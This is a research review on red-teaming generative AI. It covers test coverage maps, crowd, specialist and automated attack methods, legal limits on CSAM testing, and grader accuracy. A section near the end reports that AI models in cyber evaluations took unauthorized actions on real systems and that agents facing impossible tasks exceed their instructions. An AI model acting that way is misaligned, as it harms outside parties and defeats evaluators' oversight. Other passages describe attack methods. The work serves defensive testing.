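A single test marks a cell as touched, even with a poor prompt, and on a colored chart that cell may look the same as one with 500 good tests. The simplest remedy is to print the number of tests in every cell and set a minimum for counting it as covered. Conley and Chang typically used five attacks per model in each harm category, which would fall short of most sensible minimums.

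The company can't test every cell deeply, so it should run more tests where a failure would do more damage. Suppose it can run 12,000 tests across its 12 harms and judges two of them to be five times as severe as each of the other ten. It could first give every harm 200 tests, then divide the remaining 9,600 in proportion to severity. The two most severe harms would get 2,600 tests each and the others 680 each, compared with 1,000 each under an equal split.

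The fixed 200 tests protect against mistakes in the weights. If the company gave a harm no tests because it seemed minor, it would have little chance of discovering that the harm was serious. It could also multiply each harm's severity by its estimated prevalence.

### When labels overlap or people disagree

The map assigns each test to one cell, but harms often overlap. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, sorts the risks of products such as clinical research software into six categories and says that these can overlap. One hostile prompt might produce both a factual error and a privacy breach. If testers file it only under factual errors, the map understates privacy coverage, and someone who reads only the privacy results will miss the breach.

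Google advises developers to avoid adding noise with examples that fit several labels, which evaluation and training systems may not handle properly. This makes scores cleaner, but following the advice strictly would exclude many realistic cases, such as an edited photo of a classmate that is sexual, defamatory and a breach of privacy. It is better to allow several labels and report the number of distinct tests separately. Without that count, one prompt with two harms and two tactics would fill four cells and make the test set look broader than it is.

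Google notes that raters' background, knowledge or beliefs may also lead them to label the same content differently. Raters disagree even about fairly dull material. When Sorokin and colleagues asked ten people at BMW to rate a navigation assistant's answers, agreement was 0.62 on relevance and 0.43 on directness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement about harms and tactics could be higher or lower.

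Small disagreements add up when a map has several axes. The company's software can record the feature, language and length automatically, but people have to decide the harm and the tactic. If two people agree on the harm 85% of the time and on the tactic 85% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will put a test in the same cell only about 72% of the time.

The usual remedy is double coding, in which two people independently label a random sample of tests and then compare their labels. If they often disagree about whether a test shows "bullying" or "defamation", the company can write a clearer rule, merge the two categories, or let a test carry both labels. The pair should then label a fresh sample, because they have already discussed the first one. The company can also publish the level of agreement next to the map so that readers know not to read much into a small difference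 between two cells.

### Findings that fit no cell

The map can't show harms that are missing from the list. If nobody at the homework company thought of fake pictures of classmates, the map would have no row for them and could still be full when the app launched.

The map can also miss harms that need several features together. A student might use the chat to write a message in a teacher's style, use the picture tool to fake a screenshot of it, and share the result with the class. Testers who check each feature alone might see only a short message, an ordinary-looking picture and a working share button. Since the map allows only one feature per test, the combination has no cell. The company could add the ten possible pairs of features to the feature axis, but this would triple the map to 28,800 cells and still leave out this case, which uses three features.

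An easier way to catch both problems is to add an "other" category and track how many findings land in it. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, 14 of the 726 prompts (1.9%) had "other" as their tactic. Ten of the 14 combined tactics already on the list, two used a tactic that the list lacked, and testers were unsure about the remaining two. The list was therefore nearly complete, and allowing multiple labels per prompt would have left only four prompts in "other".

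That count covers every prompt, whether or not it worked. The homework company should also calculate what share of its failures fit no cell, because the model may not have been trained to resist tactics that nobody thought to list. If 12 of the first 60 failures fit no cell, the company should revise the map before spending more money on filling it. If only one of the next 60 fits no cell, the new map is probably better, unless the people sorting the failures have started forcing them into the nearest cell.

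Prompts that testers write to fill particular cells will nearly always fit them, so a low share of misfits among those prompts means very little. The company will learn more from failures it found in other ways, such as through open-ended testing or complaints from students, parents and teachers.

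## Which ways of searching find rare failures?

A coverage map shows which kinds of test are missing, but someone still has to come up with the inputs. Developers have four main sources: specialists, open crowds, programs that write prompts, and records of what real users have tried. These sources differ in knowledge, scale and cost, so they are likely to miss different failures.

### Specialists

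Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 it had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) advises testers to start with the damage a particular product could do and work backwards to the ways someone might cause it. A list of tactics is a poor place to start because the same model poses more risk when it summarizes patient records than when it helps people write stories.

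Specialists who know the whole product can find failures that no prompt would reveal. In a video-processing application, Microsoft's team found an outdated software component that could have let an attacker reach internal systems. Another operation showed that a model was much easier to mislead through images than through typed text.

Some failures also take expertise to recognize. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, language models can identify hate speech or explicit sexual content reasonably well, but are less reliable at judging content about medicine, cybersecurity and chemical weapons. To test how chatbots respond to users in distress, the team worked with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for telling acceptable answers from risky ones.

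The team also poses as ordinary users who mean no harm. To look for gender bias in an image generator, testers described people in everyday scenes without giving their gender, sent each description 50 times and labeled the results by hand. Fifty tries are enough to find a common bias, but a rare failure would take thousands, and specialists' time is too expensive for that many.

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe their experience without counting what each method found, so their account can't show that specialists find more than other searchers for the same money. It also comes from a large company with access to its own products. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets and found much less attention to products. Many of the interviewees wrote or chose prompts without a particular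 use or group of users in mind. Only three reported building techniques for longer conversations, and none had worked with experts outside computer science on red teaming.

Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews are weak evidence about company red teams. But a company that downloads a public dataset may inherit the habits of the people who made it. *Organization Matters* (2025), another interview study, found that practitioners had little contact with users and gave vague answers when asked whom they were trying to protect. They often tested just before a product's release, when it was too late to change much of the design.

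### Open crowds

A crowd offers more people and a wider range of backgrounds, at least in principle. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 American crowdworkers to try to make an AI assistant say harmful things, in an early experiment at Anthropic described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. At each turn of the conversation, workers saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave them two chances to catch a failure. They made 38,961 attempts and rated about 35% of them successful.

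The search was narrower than the total number of attempts suggests. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attempts. Some reused a template and changed a word or two, which let them earn more because they were paid per set of five conversations. A thousand such attempts may reveal only one kind of failure.

The crowdworkers also left gaps in coverage. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to make the models write harmful programs, although the models had been trained on code. Workers could choose topics they felt able to handle, which protected them but may help explain why child abuse and self-harm were among the less common subjects. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found a family of role-play tactics that was absent from the released data.

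Adversarial Nibbler, the public competition for image generators, gave participants the harder task of finding prompts that looked safe but produced harmful images. Participants typed a prompt and saw up to 12 images from five models, without knowing which model had made each one. If they found a harmful image, they submitted it and labeled the tactic, the harm and any group it targeted. They also rewrote the prompt to describe the harm openly.

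Between July and October 2023, 214 people tried at least one prompt in Quaye and colleagues' study, and 88 of them submitted at least one prompt-image pair. Participants tried about 12,000 different prompts in total and submitted 1,518 pairs. The median participant tried seven prompts, but one person tried 7,161 and submitted more than a third of the pairs. The researchers analyzed only a random sample of that person's work so that it wouldn't dominate the results.

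The competition was open to anyone, but the organizers promoted it mainly to academics and offered a leaderboard and a chance to publish. Website traffic suggests that more than half the participants were in North America and almost none were in Africa or Oceania. Even so, participants used two kinds of tactics that the organizers had not listed: wordplay, and exploiting gaps in the models' knowledge of religion, culture or history.

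Five professional raters judged each submission, and automatic classifiers judged the prompt and image separately. People and classifiers disagreed on about 41% of the prompts and 14% of the images. The table combines their views of the prompt with the raters' view of the image:

| Raters' view of the prompt | Classifiers' view of the prompt | Submissions | Images the raters judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
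| Safe | Safe | 657 | 64% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 504 | 87% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 132 | 37% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 227 | 73% |

(The counts add up to 1,520, two more than the reported total. "Unsafe" means that fewer than three of the five raters chose "safe", so it includes some cases where they were unsure.)

In the 504 cases, people noticed something in the wording that the classifiers missed. The 657 are closer to the competition's goal, since neither people nor classifiers flagged the prompt, yet about 420 of them came with an unsafe image. Prompts that the classifiers passed account for about 80% of all the unsafe images, so a filter that checks only prompts would have missed most of them, whereas the image classifiers caught about 86%. These shares would differ in ordinary traffic, because participants earned points for prompts that looked safe and chose the worst image they could find.

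A crowd's most distinctive findings can also be lost when other people check them. Participants labeled 407 submissions as stereotypes or bias, but a majority of raters confirmed only three. Quaye and colleagues suspect that people's backgrounds strongly affect what they see as a stereotype, and they acknowledge that the 14 raters were probably less diverse than the participants. Some of the 407 may have been mistakes, but others may have been failures that only people who know the group in the picture would notice. Organizers invite a crowd to find such failures, and a developer that keeps only what most raters confirm would lose them.

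### Automated generation

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind and New York University used a language model to write 500,000 questions for a chatbot. A classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. A crowd of people could not easily write that many questions, but generating more questions only helps find failures triggered by ones the question-writing model is reasonably likely to produce.

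The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the generator for questions that drew offensive replies. In the most successful version, the chatbot replied offensively more than 40% of the time, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the generator had learned to exploit one weakness repeatedly. The attack success rate had risen more than tenfold, yet a developer looking for different kinds of failure might have learned more from the original questions.

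Later work has found the same narrowing when the target also changes. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found in one experiment that updating the defending model delayed the loss of variety, but the experimental conditions had converged by the 24th round. A related paper, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), cites evidence that models that repeatedly learn from narrowed outputs can lose the rare ones, and argues for tracking the range of attacks alongside their success rate.

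Researchers can also reward variety directly, though this doesn't yet widen the range of attacks reliably. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), adding such a reward slightly lowered success on the kinds of attack used in training but raised it on other kinds. The successful attacks were also more varied than those from the same model without any training. But with another combination of settings, the same reward made training collapse, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

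*OpenRT* (2026) compared automated methods and found that some produced highly varied prompts while others produced nearly identical ones. The methods with more varied prompts weren't always more successful. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) says that earlier attackers that learned by trial and error had found either a limited range of successful attacks or only a few dozen new tactics over many trials.

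Automation has a clearer advantage when the input is already known and the failure is rare. A program can send an everyday request 100,000 times, which no specialist or volunteer would do. Microsoft uses its open-source tool PyRIT partly to estimate how likely a failure is once someone has found it. Elsewhere, participants in *Organization Matters* reported limited use of automated red-teaming tools and widespread distrust of them.

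A program also misses any failure that its grader doesn't detect. Perez and colleagues used a classifier that detected offensive language, so a polite but dangerous answer would have passed. To search for other harms, such as leaked personal information, they had to change the questions or the grader.

### Attempts collected from real users

Four of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed built datasets from people's interactions with models. One collected posts from an online forum where users of a humanlike chatbot discussed how to "tame" it, read them, and then sorted them into six types of risk. Another practitioner chose 22 categories in advance and ran sessions to test models in Spanish and Basque. Reading the posts before sorting them makes it easier to notice an unexpected harm, but results are easier to compare when the categories are fixed in advance.

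Users know things about a product that an outside tester may not, such as which features people combine and what they find funny. The requests to Grok on X showed that where people make a request can matter as much as its wording, so a dataset should record both.

Forum posts are a skewed sample, though. People are more likely to share a trick that worked than 20 that failed, and someone who wants to harass a classmate may tell nobody. A company's own records include the failures and private attempts, but they have the same problems with privacy, filtering and missing features as any test built from past traffic. There can also be too much material. One practitioner organized a competition that produced more than two million interactions, far too many for people to review.

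### The effect of instructions

The same searcher can find different things under different instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on AI risks, lists instructions among the factors that can significantly change red-teaming results, along with the team's members, the number of attack rounds and whether the model can use tools. These factors also affect which risks the team explores. The report warns that finding no risk doesn't mean the risk is low, especially when a team has limited access or resources.

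Running more than one round of testing lets testers follow up on what they found earlier. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of published exercises, found that some organizations ran only one round, while others used the first results to choose where to look next. It also found that subject experts, academics and AI companies prioritized different risks.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tried to measure the effect of instructions alone. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises, including Anthropic's from 2022, and had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. An automated attacker wrote 100 prompts for each version and sent them to five models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results.

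Instructions that included examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined the harm succeeded less often than those that didn't, at 15.1% compared with 18.7%. Short and long instructions both succeeded more often than medium-length ones. The same patterns appeared when the researchers used a more capable commercial model as the attacker or the target.

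The effects of examples and definitions are less certain than one might expect from the large number of attacks. Each of the five original documents either had examples or didn't, so any other difference between the documents could explain the results. The researchers did vary the level of detail themselves, and for physical harm the success rate fell from 14.6% when the instructions named only the broad category to 12.5% when they named a specific danger. A company may still need specific instructions, because an attacker with a broad assignment can choose something easier and may never test the danger that matters most.

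The experiment involved no human testers and measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many kinds of failure they found. But it does show that a red-team result is hard to interpret without knowing the instructions. If the company behind the homework helper tells testers to look for "inappropriate pictures" and they find no fake screenshots of teachers' messages, the reason may be that nobody asked them to look for any.

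### Do different searchers find the same failures?

Combining searchers helps only if each finds failures that the others miss. Suppose that specialists and an automated tool each find 40 kinds of failure in the homework helper. If 35 of these are the same, the second search adds only five and the company knows of 45 kinds in total, compared with 75 if only five are the same.

The best evidence that different human groups find different failures is the role-play family that Anthropic's staff found and its crowd didn't. One missing family shows that a large crowd can overlook something important, but not how much the two groups' findings overlapped overall. Perez and colleagues also compared their generated questions with questions that paid people had written to provoke chatbots. About 36% of the human questions were offensive, compared with at most 19% of the generated ones. The researchers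 took this as a sign that people and programs find different failures, but it shows only that their questions differ, and a rude question and a polite one can expose the same weakness.

Totals also don't show whether human experts find vulnerabilities that automated methods miss. In the comparison by Wei, Chen and colleagues, human experts found 12 vulnerabilities and the best automated method found 47. Depending on how much the two lists overlap, the experts added anywhere from no new vulnerabilities to 12, which would be about a fifth of the combined 59.

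*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compared how well people and an AI agent found security flaws in a real network. The agent missed some flaws that people found, but when the researchers gave it hints about four flaws, it found each at least once. They concluded that the agent was mainly bad at recognizing where to look, not at carrying out the attack. This result may not fully apply to testing generative models, because a network flaw is easier to confirm than a harmful picture or conversation.

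A developer could run the same check on its own red team. When people find a failure that the automated tool missed, testers can give the tool a general hint and run it again. If the tool now finds the failure, people can supply ideas and the tool can explore variations. If the tool still misses it, people need to search that area themselves.

Overlap between two searches is also easy to misread. Little overlap may mean that many failures remain, or only that one team tested the chat while the other tested the picture tool. Heavy overlap may mean that few failures remain, or that the teams drew on a shared source. Teams that start from the same dataset are likely to find the same failures and miss the same ones. Ten of the 22 practitioners in the interview study reused existing datasets, and several adopted the harm categories along with the prompts.

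To make the comparison meaningful, both teams should search the same version of the product for the same harms, without seeing each other's results. They also have to agree on what counts as the same failure, or they will count 500 variations of one template as 500 discoveries. If the searches are independent enough, the number of failures found by both teams can help estimate how many remain undiscovered.

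The homework company could then decide where to spend its next month of testing. Suppose that an automated tool and a group of teachers cost the same to run for a week. The tool finds 300 failures, including two of a new kind, while the teachers find six, including four of a new kind. The company should run the tool again if it wants to know how often known failures happen, but to find more of the long tail, it should pay for another week of testing by teachers, preferably from different schools.

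## Which inputs can testers not lawfully or safely try?

Some inputs go untested no matter who does the testing, because the test itself could be a crime or could hurt someone. The clearest case is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A tester would normally check whether an image generator can produce it by asking for it and looking at the result, but in many countries making or possessing such an image is illegal, even for testing.

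There are good reasons for the law to cover artificial images. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) rejects the argument that such images are less harmful because they have no direct victim. People have used AI to make sexual images of children with no history of abuse, to make new images of known survivors, and to help with grooming and extortion. An image generated in a test could also hurt someone if it resembled a real child and leaked.

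### Authorized testing in the United Kingdom

The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (November 2025) acknowledged that the law either barred companies from testing whether their models could produce CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images, or exposed them to serious legal risk if they did. Developers therefore couldn't check whether their safeguards worked.

Parliament has since passed the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Two of its sections, in force since June 29, 2026, let a government minister create a legal defense for government-authorized testers. The defense can cover many offenses, including making indecent images of children and creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the planned defense would also cover tests of whether a model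 gives advice on grooming.

These sections protect a tester only after the government has written regulations, Parliament has approved them, and the government has authorized that tester. The government doesn't appear to have made any regulations yet, so a developer that began testing in reliance on the new Act could still be prosecuted. The regulations may also set conditions, impose fees, and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

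Once a further section comes into force, the Act will also make it a crime to make or possess a tool designed or adapted to produce CSAM, punishable by up to five years in prison. A red team that modified a model to test how easily its safeguards can be removed might create such a tool. Trying to prevent crime is a defense, but the team would have to prove in court that this was its purpose. The authorization scheme can cover this offense too.

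According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, authorized testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove CSAM from the internet. The scheme permits testing but does not require it. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC argued that testing should be mandatory. A member of Parliament later asked what effect a legal requirement might have. The minister did not commit the government to one, but said that "no option is off the table", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

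### No clear protection in the United States

Whether AI-generated CSAM is illegal in the United States depends partly on what the image shows. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, explained that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated CSAM but not, for example, fake pornographic images of teenage girls (Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*). *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*, a blog post by the law firm Traverse Legal, adds that a federal statute, Section 1466A, can apply even when no real child exists if the image is legally obscene. These distinctions are of little help to testers, who can't know whether an output is legal until the model has produced it.

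After the Grok scandal, Pfefferkorn called on Congress to create a safe harbor, a legal protection for developers who test their models responsibly for CSAM. Newser reports that she compared the situation with cybersecurity, where the Justice Department protected good-faith researchers only in 2022, after major Russian hacks. A statute would be more secure than that protection, which was a policy for federal prosecutors that a later administration could withdraw.

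A safe harbor would remove an obstacle to testing, but it wouldn't give companies a reason to test. The Pixel Envy blog post *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* supports Pfefferkorn's proposal but expresses doubt that xAI is much interested in making its model safer. Legal limits on testing also can't fully explain what happened with Grok, because a tester could lawfully have asked it to put an artificial adult in a bikini and would have learned a good deal about the problems that followed.

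### Lawful substitutes

The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child abuse, published guidance on this problem in July 2026. The Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) advises companies to have legal and child-safety experts decide which risks they can test directly and which need "lawful proxies or adjacent scenarios". It acknowledges that the legal limits reduce what testing can reveal, but doesn't give examples of proxies. These are some of the possibilities:

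| Substitute | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Request a sexual edit of an artificial adult | Whether the product makes such edits at all | Whether it treats pictures of children differently |
| Test each detector separately, on lawful pictures | Whether it recognizes adult nudity, or a child in an ordinary photo | Whether the detectors work on an illegal picture |
| Send requests to the input filter with the model disconnected | Which requests the filter blocks | What the model would do with the others |
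| Disconnect the image tool from the chat model | Whether the chat model tries to use the tool | What the tool would produce, and whether a later filter would stop it |

Testers need legal advice even for the last two. Requesting a fake intimate image of an adult can be an offense in Britain, so a test that names a real person may be unlawful even if the model produces no image.

Testing a filter's parts separately can give false confidence. Suppose a filter blocks a picture only if one detector finds sexual content and another finds a child. In tests, the first detector finds sexual content in 98% of lawful sexual images of adults, and the second recognizes 95% of children in ordinary photographs. If both rates held for illegal images, the filter would catch 93% to 95% of them, depending on how much the detectors' mistakes overlapped. But if the second detector recognized only 70% of children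 in sexualized images, which the separate tests would not reveal, the filter would catch only 68% to 70%.

How useful a substitute is also depends on the platform's rules. The homework helper should refuse sexual edits of anyone, so a test with an artificial adult checks a rule that also protects children. If the helper fails that test, the company has good reason to fear that it would make sexual edits of children too. A site that allows adult pornography permits the same edit, so the test provides almost no evidence about whether the site protects children.

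Most of these substitutes also test one request at a time, whereas the Technology Coalition recommends including multi-step interactions. Even multi-step tests may miss the harm if someone uses three companies' products in turn, because each company may see only a harmless-looking part. Permission to generate illegal images in a test would not solve this unless testers could also follow the whole sequence.

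The coalition also advises companies to plan for accidents, because even a lawful test can produce illegal material. A company must report such material to the relevant authority, which in the United States is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Pfefferkorn warned in 2024 that AI-generated images would overload NCMEC's reporting system, which already received more than 30 million reports a year. The coalition has therefore created a standard template that companies can use to tell NCMEC and the police when a picture came from a test, so that they don't search for a suspect or victim who may not exist.

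### Real people's faces and names

Testers need consent to use a real person's photograph in a test that might produce a degrading picture. Bouchaud and Semenzin avoided the problem by using an AI-generated photograph when they tested models on Hugging Face. This avoids degrading a real person, but it can't show, for example, whether a product recognizes a celebrity and refuses to alter their photograph.

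Adult volunteers make the test more realistic. They should know what the model might produce, who will see it and when the company will delete it, and they should be able to withdraw. But they can't stand in for children or for a famous person whose face the model learned in training. A parent's permission would not make a sexual image of a child lawful.

Real names raise a similar problem. To test whether the homework helper will write a false accusation against a teacher, the company can invent a name. But an invented name can't show whether the helper would add true details about a real teacher, such as where she works, that make the story more believable. The company could test that with a teacher who agreed to take part, as long as the story wasn't shared outside the test.

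### Harm to the testers

Someone may have to look at what the model produces. The red teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* worked in China. All had handled harmful AI-generated content, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. The paper cites earlier research in which responsible-AI work, such as bias audits and harm assessments, fell disproportionately on practitioners from minority groups and often led to emotional strain and burnout. That research covered much more than viewing abusive images, so it doesn't measure the effect of viewing them alone.

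Protecting testers can leave some topics untested, as may have happened when Anthropic let its crowdworkers choose their topics. A company can blur images or have software screen them first, but blurring may hide the detail that makes an image harmful, and the software will miss some cases. The company could instead pay testers the same when they decline a topic and recruit trained specialists for the topics that everyone declines, which would protect testers and still get those topics tested.

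The British government planned for a group of experts to work alongside its testing scheme, helping to prevent leaks and supporting researchers affected by the work, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025).

### Tests that reach real systems

Tests of agents can also harm people outside the test. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and an outside evaluator's test environment gave them internet access by mistake. Days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's own tests, for which it had deliberately given the model internet access.

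Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes the response. The company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its own, then resumed both with new precautions. By default, these evaluations now run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access and no outside connection except to the model itself. Testers should verify this isolation before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the evaluator to establish whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its assigned task.

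Testing an agent in a sandbox is safer but changes what the test measures. The agent can't encounter a website that has just changed or a stranger who replies to its message, so repeating the test won't reveal failures that depend on them. Li and colleagues' comparison of agent benchmarks also suggests that simplified environments can miss unsafe behavior.

The test environment can also cause behavior that would not occur elsewhere. Anthropic warns that when a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for another way to finish, which makes them more likely to exceed their instructions. Cutting off internet access can put a target out of reach or make a task impossible, so evaluators should first confirm that the task is still solvable. In the July incidents, the models had been told they had no internet access when they did, which may have led them to doubt that the systems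 they found were real. Anthropic now advises evaluators to tell a model not to use the internet instead of claiming it can't.

Testers can run an agent in more realistic conditions if a monitor stops it at its first forbidden action. This protects outsiders, but testers never learn what the agent would have done next. They could continue the run in a simulation, but the later steps would be less realistic.

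The same trade-off applies to ordinary products. Testers could have tried Grok's picture editing in a private copy of X with artificial photographs and invented accounts. That would have shown whether Grok made the pictures and posted them under the original photograph, but not whether thousands of people would copy the request. Testing in public threads might have shown that, but it would also have published the abuse. A developer can run most tests in isolation and then a few in a small, closely watched trial, starting with features whose mistakes it can undo.

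### Declaring the gap

When a developer can't run a test, declaring the gap is better than reporting a substitute as coverage. The homework company's map has 9,600 cells, 800 for each of the 12 harms. Suppose the company ran 30 tests with artificial adults for each of the 800 cells on child sexual exploitation and saw no failures. If it reported those 24,000 results as coverage of that harm, they would seem to rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 8,000. At best, they support that figure for artificial adults, and the rate for children could be higher or lower.

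The company should give the substitute its own row and mark the original cells as untested, with the reason. Untested cells also need a different mark from impossible ones, since students may well try inputs that testers are not allowed to try. The Technology Coalition recommends that companies publish the known limitations of their tests, and advises readers to limit what they conclude from the results when context is missing. Its members have an interest in discouraging simple counts of failures, but this advice would also make it harder for them to present a weak test as a strong one.

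Declaring gaps in testing might show abusers where to try, so the company should name the kind of harm and leave out the details of any weakness. A company could also blame the law for tests that it didn't want to pay for. Readers can check this more easily if the company identifies the legal obstacle and lists the lawful substitutes it tried.

A company can also respond to a declared gap by changing the product. If the homework company can't test whether its picture editor would sexualize a 14-year-old, it could stop the editor from accepting photographs of people. Students could then no longer put themselves in a history poster. The company would still have to test whether the block worked, but it could do that with ordinary photographs.

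## How far can the verdict on each test be trusted?

Every result in a coverage map depends on a grader's judgment of whether an output was harmful. Suppose the homework company runs 30 tests in one cell and the grader flags none. If the grader never misses a harmful output, this rules out a failure rate above about 10%. If it catches only one harmful output in five, the same result rules out only rates above about 48%.

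Some model graders may miss most defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, found that a model grader caught about a fifth of the defect patterns. The study concludes that when such a grader reports no failures, nobody can put a limit on the true failure rate without independent human checks.

### When harmful outputs are rare

Graders also raise false alarms, which matter most when harm is rare. Suppose a platform produces a million outputs and 1,000 of them are harmful. The grader catches 95% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

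| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,930 | 979,070 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 20,930 flags, or 4.5%, are correct. If the company reported the flagged share as its failure rate, it would report 2.1% when the true rate is 0.1%. The grader classifies 98% of all outputs correctly, but a grader that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% correctly.

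If half the outputs in a red-team test set were harmful, about 98% of the same grader's flags would be right. A company that checks its grader only on such a set can therefore be surprised by how much larger the share of wrong flags is on ordinary traffic, where harmful outputs are rarer.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates what share of views go to posts that break its rules. They calculate that when 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false-alarm rate of just 0.1% makes about half of the flags wrong. Pinterest therefore tunes its grader mainly to avoid false alarms, as long as it still catches enough violations. It also treats a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect until people have checked it. OpenAI similarly says in *Strengthening ChatGPT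 responses in sensitive conversations* that conversations suggesting psychosis or suicidal thinking are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly change the rates it reports.

### Correcting the count

If the company knows how often its grader errs, it can correct the measured rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (r − f)

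r is the share of harmful outputs that the grader catches, and f is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. In the example, (0.02093 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02) gives 0.001, the true rate of 0.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for model graders, with r and f estimated from human-labeled outputs.

When harms are rare, the formula needs a very precise value of f. If f were 2% but the company estimated it at 1.9%, the formula would give a harm rate of 0.21%, twice the true rate. An estimate of 2.1% would give a negative number. Measuring f to within a tenth of a percentage point would require people to check about 75,000 harmless outputs. The correction also becomes unstable when r and f are close together, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, because the grader can then barely tell harmful outputs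 from harmless ones.

Stratified human review avoids this problem by using the grader only to sort the outputs into groups, such as flagged and not flagged. People review a random sample from each group, and the company multiplies the harmful share of each sample by the size of its group, then adds up the results. If people reviewed 1,000 of the flagged outputs, they would find about 45 harmful ones. That gives an estimate of 950 harmful outputs in the flagged group, give or take 270. A random 1,000 from the whole million would contain about one harmful output.

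Harmful outputs are harder to count among those the grader did not flag. Only 50 of these 979,070 outputs are harmful, so a sample of 1,000 has about a 5% chance of including one. If it does, the company's estimate rises by 979. The method is right on average, but any single estimate will usually be slightly too low and occasionally about twice the true number. The company can improve its chances of an accurate estimate by splitting this group according to how close the grader came to flagging each output, and reviewing more of those it nearly flagged.

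A bad sorting model wastes reviewers' time but doesn't bias the estimate, since people make the final decisions (*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) makes this point about online comments). Pinterest gives each post its own chance of selection, which is higher for posts that get more views or look riskier, and its estimate gives less weight to the posts it was more likely to pick. In a year of daily use, this sampling method raised the share of violations in the samples 6- to 11-fold, depending on the policy. But in a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, too strong a preference for risky posts made the margin of error almost three times as wide as a moderate preference did.

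### How well model graders agree with people

Raw agreement between graders can be misleading. If two graders each call 95% of outputs safe at random, they will agree about 90% of the time. Researchers therefore use measures such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Agreement between model graders and people varies widely. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared a model grader with one person on 185 answers in English, Chinese or a mixture of both. Kappa was 0.86 for whether an answer unsafely complied with a request. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a grader with human experts on 100 counseling conversations and found a kappa of only 0.33 to 0.39, although they agreed on 78% to 87% of the conversations. The grader caught more than 90% of the responses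 the experts considered harmful, so it probably did worse at recognizing acceptable ones. Kappa also tends to be low when nearly all the examples belong to one class.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models grade the same answers. On answers to English-language requests about violence, crime and similar subjects, the models' agreement on safety, measured by alpha, was 0.60. On answers that gave advice in regulated fields or made decisions about people, such as estimating their credit scores, alpha was −0.04, slightly worse than chance. Much of this disagreement came from differences over what counts as unsafe. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of these answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other graders mostly accepted them.

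The researchers had no expert verdicts to compare with, so they can't say which grader was right, and graders that agree could all be wrong. But the result is a good reason not to let a general-purpose grader decide what counts as safe advice from the homework helper, which gets questions about diets and sleep.

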